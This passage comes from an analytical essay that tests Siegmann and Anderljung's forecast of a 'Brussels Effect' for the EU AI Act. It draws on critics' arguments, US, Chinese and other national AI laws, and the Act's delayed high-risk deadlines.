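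Crum presents Asress Gikay as an even stronger critic, who thinks over-regulation will drive innovation out of Europe. Gikay's own argument in *Risks, innovation, and adaptability in the UK's incrementalism* (2024) is more balanced, with examples of both excessive regulation and under-regulation in the Act. He blames both on sorting AI systems into fixed risk categories, an approach he thinks the EU chose largely to stay consistent with its product safety laws. A use can be classed as high-risk even if the harm rarely occurs, while new dangers may fall outside the categories.

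Gikay recommends that Britain reject these categories. Under the British government's plan, each regulator would apply five common principles in its own sector. Gikay would add a general principle for judging risk in context, which he expects to reduce unnecessary compliance costs. His article is mainly about whether Britain should copy the Act, whereas the report tried to predict whether governments would. If he persuades governments that the Act would not serve their goals, the report's forecast for the blueprint channel becomes less likely to come true.

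Even so, Gikay mainly criticizes the Act's system of risk categories, which Siegmann and Anderljung thought other governments might reject while still borrowing the EU's requirements. He also points out that British companies selling AI in the EU will have to meet those requirements anyway.

Cost is a more serious problem for the forecast. Siegmann and Anderljung warned that a very expensive Act could shrink the EU's share of the world AI market and so reduce companies' incentive to build everything to EU standards. The Commission described its cost estimate as a theoretical maximum because it assumed that companies were not yet meeting any of the requirements. If real costs turn out much higher, over-regulation would weaken the Brussels Effect in the way the report described.

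### Crum's alternative

Crum places Siegmann and Anderljung at the optimistic end of this debate, writing that they are "particularly confident" about the Act's impact on AI regulation worldwide. They are more confident than Engler, Pagallo and Gikay, but the phrase is misleading as a description of their own position. They drew only tentative conclusions about parts of the Act, and they were least sure about regulation, finding the spread of EU rules into foreign law "even more difficult to assess" than changes by companies. Crum could have found some support in their executive summary, which describes EU regulation of AI as "poised to have a similarly global impact" to the GDPR.

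Crum proposes that "experimentalist governance" describes the Act's influence better than the Brussels Effect does. Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin developed this theory for situations in which many governments face the same problem and none knows the best solution. Each government chooses its own rules, watches how other governments' rules work, and borrows selectively, so the EU learns from others as well as influencing them. Their policies may converge over time or stay different where circumstances differ. Crum treats the two theories as points on a spectrum, with the Brussels Effect at the end where everyone recognises the EU as the rule-setter.

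He gives two main reasons for placing the AI Act nearer the experimentalist end. The first is that he expects a fragmented market in which companies can easily adapt their products to different countries. Customers can often replace one AI model with another, so AI applications lack the network effects that tie people to a social media platform.

This argument is convincing for much business software, but Crum extends it to AI in cars and medical devices, where he thinks separate versions are especially easy to make. Engler and Anderljung, who disagreed about much else, both thought that separate versions of a medical device would be costly. Crum also argues that one model can be replaced with another, but this does not mean that a developer can cheaply train two versions of the same model. Even if a customer can choose from ten models, each developer may still sell a single version worldwide.

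His second, stronger reason comes from the text of the Act. Its bans and its disclosure duty for chatbots are fairly specific, and Crum thinks other governments may well copy the bans. Most of the rest sets out procedures. A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks and document its choices, but European standards bodies still have to decide what is good enough. National authorities supervise most of these systems, while a central AI Office within the Commission supervises general-purpose models under a code of practice that it draws up with companies, academics and civil society. Crum sees these as two competing approaches, one of which may eventually prevail. Because the law leaves so much undecided, he doubts that other countries will adopt it as their standard.

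Siegmann and Anderljung had been most hopeful about these requirements being adopted abroad. If the standards bodies produce clear standards that other governments adopt, Crum's objection becomes much weaker. But as Crum points out, the standards bodies also work closely with international partners, so the finished standards may not be purely European.

Some of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. Siegmann and Anderljung's blueprint channel includes governments that wait to see whether EU rules work before adopting them, but Crum would call this experimentalist learning. His complaint that Bradford portrays regulation as a battle between rival empires applies less to the report, which counts cooperation through international bodies as one of the main ways EU rules can spread.

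The two theories differ over the direction of influence. A foreign law with a few clauses from the AI Act would fit both. If the EU changed its own requirements after seeing how another country's rules worked, that would support Crum's theory, because the report describes how EU rules spread abroad but barely covers what the EU might learn from other countries.

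## Did the United States, China and other governments follow the EU?

Another objection to the forecast is that the countries with the leading AI companies make their own rules. Euronews' *Laws, pledges or an iron grip?* (2026) describes the American, Chinese and European approaches to AI as sharply different. But Siegmann and Anderljung did not predict that the United States would copy the EU, and they expected EU law to influence smaller countries most.

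### The forecasts for Washington and Beijing

Siegmann and Anderljung thought the US federal government was "much less likely" than smaller jurisdictions to pass EU-inspired laws, because American law had rarely adopted EU rules. One exception was REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which lawmakers cited in reforms in California, Massachusetts and Maine and in a federal bill. The political scientist David Vogel had found that American rules on health, safety and environmental risks were stricter than Europe's from the 1960s to about 1990 and laxer afterwards. The five largest American technology companies spent about €56 million on lobbying in the United States in 2020, more than twice their yearly spending in the EU.

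Siegmann and Anderljung thought EU-like rules might reach US federal law through the states. If California passed such rules, companies would probably fight them at first, then press Congress for a similar national law so that their competitors had to comply too. American car emission standards had spread from the states to the federal government in this way.

China had a longer record of borrowing from EU law, having drawn on it for rules on data protection, hazardous substances, competition and labels for genetically modified food. Siegmann and Anderljung thought China might also borrow the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, although it was already ahead of the EU in regulating recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. They did not expect China to limit its government's use of AI for surveillance or censorship. Its 2021 privacy law had protected citizens against companies but not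 against the state.

Siegmann and Anderljung also expected the Brussels Effect to be larger than any "Washington Effect" or "Beijing Effect". American rules were unlikely to be stricter than the EU's, so companies would have no reason to adopt them worldwide. Chinese rules might be stricter, but many global companies already made separate products for China. Beijing's best chance was to influence governments that shared its aims, or to spread its rules through Chinese exports.

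### American federal and state law

The forecast for the US federal government has held so far. In the November 2025 paper *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, Mok notes that Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required companies to report safety tests. In July 2025 Trump published an action plan aimed at beating China in AI.

Congress has discussed binding rules but has not passed them. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft bill that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would also suspend state laws for three years. Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would go further.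 Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that the bill would create a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models and let the government stop the release of unsafe ones. It would also override state AI laws.

By mid-September, Everett and Gold thought Congress had almost lost its chance to act before the midterm elections (*Congress' AI safety window is closing*, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump still opposed regulation. Democrats won both chambers in November. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive, but thinks a federal standard and closer ties to Europe are now possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

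Even if Congress passed one of these drafts, that would be weak evidence of EU influence. The drafts address catastrophic risk, so they overlap with the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models, but they have little to do with its requirements for systems used in hiring or credit, which Siegmann and Anderljung thought most likely to spread abroad. A power to block models before release might also make American law stricter than the EU's in that respect, which Siegmann and Anderljung did not expect.

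Colorado provides the best American evidence for the forecast. In 2024 it passed a law on "high-risk" AI systems that affect important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, notes that American lawyers have described the law as influenced by the EU's approach. In 2025 the legislature delayed the law's start date.

California and New York have passed laws aimed at the developers of the most advanced models. California's law requires them to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. These duties resemble some of the EU's, but there is a domestic source. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a survey from the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), calls both states' laws broadly consistent with Biden's earlier federal policy. Bradford, however, argued that states might use EU rules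 as a template, as California did for privacy, in an August 2025 essay for The New York Times, reprinted in The Salt Lake Tribune as *Trump wants to let A.I. run wild. This might stop him*.

The EU may therefore have some influence through the states, but this need not lead to EU-like federal law. Siegmann and Anderljung assumed that Congress would extend the states' rules to the whole country. Both drafts would instead override state laws, so Congress could replace rules that resemble the EU's with weaker or different ones.

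### China's own course

The Chinese rules that Bradford describes bind companies and protect the state. For example, providers of generative AI must not undermine censorship, and they must not infringe intellectual property when they train their models. Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that China's rules would not restrict the government's own use of AI, and these rules do not. China's record fits this half of their forecast better than the other half.

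Evidence of borrowing is harder to find. Almada wrote in March 2025 that China had largely taken its own approach, and neither he, Mok nor Bradford names a Chinese AI rule that came from the AI Act. China could still have borrowed from the Commission's draft, because its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, almost a year after the draft was published, though more than two years before the Act entered into force. Siegmann and Anderljung saw common features in the draft and the Chinese rules. They also wondered whether China's draft rules on deepfakes, which required disclosure to viewers, took that idea from California's 2018 law on bots, but found no evidence either way.

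China has also tried to shape rules abroad. Mok describes the plan for global AI governance that it announced in July 2025, three days after Trump's action plan. China's plan offers other countries technology and cooperation, and proposes that the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, take the lead in setting AI standards. Mok gives no example of a country that has adopted Chinese AI rules as a result.

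The prediction that the EU would have more influence than the United States or China therefore looks right. But even modest EU influence would be enough to fulfil it, because the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law for others to copy.

### Laws in other countries

Anda Bologa, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington, found in a 2025 survey that the AI Act was inspiring few other governments. The table combines her findings with later events.

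| Country | What its government did | Resemblance to the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Passed an AI law in December 2024, in effect since January 2026 | Special duties for "high-impact" systems, but no compulsory outside audit, and fines of at most about €21,000 |
| Brazil | Senate passed a bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house | Levels of risk like the EU's, though industry pressure weakened some of the high-risk rules |
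| Canada | Introduced a bill in 2022, which lapsed in January 2025 | Duties for "high-impact" systems |
| Japan | Passed a law to promote AI in May 2025 | Little, since it relies on voluntary cooperation |
| Vietnam | Passed an AI law in December 2025 | Sorts systems by risk |
| Peru | Passed two AI laws | Follows the EU's blueprint, with weak oversight |
| Norway | Began adopting the AI Act itself | Complete |
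| Switzerland | Chose limited changes to existing laws | Little, though it wants to remain compatible |

Bologa also found that Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Singapore preferred lighter approaches. Norway is weak evidence of a Brussels Effect because it belongs to the European Economic Area and adopts most EU single-market law anyway. Canada is weaker evidence than CEPA suggests because the survey treats its bill as still pending, which it no longer is.

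Whether South Korea followed the EU depends on which features of its AI law one counts. Bradford calls the law "a version of the AI Act". CEPA stresses that developers need only file a risk review with a ministry, and that officials do most of their checking after a product is on sale. Almada groups it with Japan's law as focused on innovation. Like the EU's, the Korean law requires companies to manage risks and provide human oversight for high-impact systems, but its enforcement is much lighter. Siegmann and Anderljung had expected governments to borrow requirements while rejecting other parts of the Act.

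### Copying or the same answer?

Siegmann and Anderljung suggested telling copying from coincidence by checking which law came first and tracing the path of influence. By that standard, Brazil is the strongest case. The lawmaker responsible for a 2021 bill in its lower house named the EU's work as the main inspiration, and the Senate then told a commission to consider the EU's approach. The 2021 bill left regulation largely to each sector's existing authorities, so the EU seems to have inspired one quite different from its own legislation. The later Senate bill was closer to the AI Act and, according to Almada, was meant to strengthen its protection of fundamental rights.

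Similar wording can also come from a common source. The AI Act's definition of an AI system draws on one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and a government that uses the same definition may have taken it from the OECD. However, the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI had helped shape the OECD's principles, which 42 countries signed. Almada adds that regulators share ways of thinking about risk that are older than any AI law. The presence of risk categories in Vietnam's law therefore doesn't show whether they came from Brussels or from these shared ideas.

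CERRE finds that American federal policy has moved closer to China's, because Washington now wants influence over everything from chips to applications. CERRE attributes this shift to the race with China, so the similarity comes from rivalry rather than the spread of Chinese rules.

### Sceptics and supporters

Almada, one of the writers who have assessed the AI Act's influence since 2025, cites Siegmann and Anderljung's report for the view that some AI markets meet the conditions for a Brussels Effect. He then explains why he expects the Act to have less influence than the GDPR. One practical obstacle is a shortage of people abroad with the technical and legal expertise to run a system like the Act's. There are also political obstacles. Companies may lobby against EU-like rules if they can make a separate product for Europe, and governments that want digital independence may deliberately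 avoid the EU's model. Almada presents these as hypotheses that only time can test.

Bologa's piece for CEPA doesn't mention the report, but it has the most direct evidence because she looked at what governments had done. However, she did so only about a year after the AI Act entered into force. Siegmann and Anderljung, writing four years after the GDPR took effect, could name only six countries that had already adopted similar rules. Finding few countries with rules like the AI Act's in 2025 is therefore only weak evidence that the Brussels Effect has failed, though governments had been able to read the Commission's draft since 2021.

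Bologa blames the Act's complexity, its arrival before international agreements on AI, and the high costs it imposes before launch. She partly overstates the costs when she writes that start-ups must pay auditors before they launch, because most providers of high-risk systems can assess their own systems.

Mok does not mention the report either, and he compares national strategies more than legal texts. He argues that the Brussels Effect worked for privacy and online services because a few large companies wanted access to the EU's single market. With AI, governments are competing through subsidies and export controls, and many want their own AI companies and models trained in their own languages. This is a reason to expect less EU influence, though he does not measure how much influence the EU has had. If he is right, the report's forecast about companies is also weaker, because it depends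 on multinational suppliers. Mok wants the EU to stop relying on its market for influence and to lead actively on standards and human rights.

Bradford had already responded to such doubts in the August 2025 essay, which also doesn't mention the report. She wrote that the Brussels Effect could "at least partly hold" for AI. She noted that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, although Meta had accused the EU of overreach, and that Australia, Brazil, Canada and India were working on AI laws. Signing the code shows that a company accepts it in Europe, and a country can work on an AI law without following the EU, so her evidence does more to show that a Brussels Effect is possible than that one is under way.

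The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a June 2026 opinion article that does not discuss the report, makes a stronger claim. It cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that mention the AI Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU, with more of these in the United States than in any other country.

The figure includes companies that must obey the Act because they sell AI systems in the EU, so it does not measure a de facto effect. Most of the reasons the article gives apply only to compliance in Europe: access to the EU market, the Act's reach beyond Europe, and fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover. The article also argues that separate governance systems for each market may cost too much. This argument is relevant to the report's forecast, but the article offers no evidence that companies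 have reached that conclusion.

The sceptics mostly discuss governments, while the case for a revival rests on companies. The sceptics have the better evidence on governments, since few governments have adopted anything as demanding as the AI Act, and the laws that most resemble it tend to be unfinished or weakly enforced. This fits the cautious forecast in the detailed discussion in "The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence" better than the comparison with the GDPR in its executive summary.

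### American pressure on the EU

Siegmann and Anderljung mainly considered whether EU rules would reach the United States, and gave little attention to the possibility that the US government would try to change those rules. Bradford describes several such attempts in 2025. Vice President JD Vance called the AI Act "excessive", and Trump repeatedly accused the EU of targeting American companies. European officials feared tariffs or the loss of American security guarantees. In a trade deal that year, the EU agreed to buy more American energy and weapons but made no concessions on technology rules.

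Meta also sought the Trump administration's help against the EU, the reverse of what Bradford's lobbying mechanism predicts. Objections have continued. In *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Nagrath (2026) argued that the Act burdens American companies most and could help China catch up.

The pressure also damaged the multilateral channel. The report had found this channel promising partly because the EU and the United States had set up a joint Trade and Technology Council in 2021 and together accounted for more than half of world AI spending. Bradford writes that the American retreat from AI governance undermined this cooperation. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a Financial Times report that Brussels has renewed its push for a global agreement since the midterms,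 through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Such an agreement could spread EU ideas, but it would also have to include American and perhaps Chinese ones.

### Does the delay count against the forecast?

The EU has also delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. These were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and in August 2027 for products under EU safety law. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

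The delay followed American pressure, but Europeans also wanted changes. Bradford noted that a growing number of European companies and lawmakers were asking for looser rules after the Draghi report, a major review of Europe's competitiveness, criticised burdensome regulation. Mok found similar complaints in France and Germany. Bradford's forecast was conditional on the EU resisting pressure from both the United States and within Europe, and the EU has only partly done so.

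The postponement does little to weaken the report's assumption about stringency, which requires EU rules to be stricter than others in at least one respect. The high-risk requirements are still law, and the same amendment added a ban on apps that create fake nude images of people. But a company has no reason to follow an EU requirement for its customers in Texas before that requirement applies in Europe, and repeated delays would give companies reason to doubt that it ever will.

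The assumption about regulatory capacity looks weaker. For example, some organisations that use high-risk systems must first assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Commission was still asking for comments on a draft template for these assessments, with a deadline of 15 January 2027. Under the original timetable, the duty would already have applied for months. The report's executive summary says the EU has "high regulatory capacity", but the detailed discussion warns that it might have less for AI, and the delay supports that warning.

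The Commission has been more active on general-purpose models, for which companies' duties already apply. It has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, where these affected the EU, and what they changed afterwards. But several civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers complained in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those claims.

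The EU's delay could still help the forecast come true if it produces clearer rules, which Siegmann and Anderljung expected to spread further. But it has also reduced the EU's advantage from moving first, because many companies have been able to put off paying for EU compliance, while South Korea's law has taken effect.

The main forecast about companies therefore cannot be fully tested before the new dates. Medical devices, the report's strongest case, fall under the later date, August 2028. Manufacturers plan these products years ahead, so some may adopt the requirements worldwide before then, which would support the forecast. If none do, they may only be waiting for the deadline.
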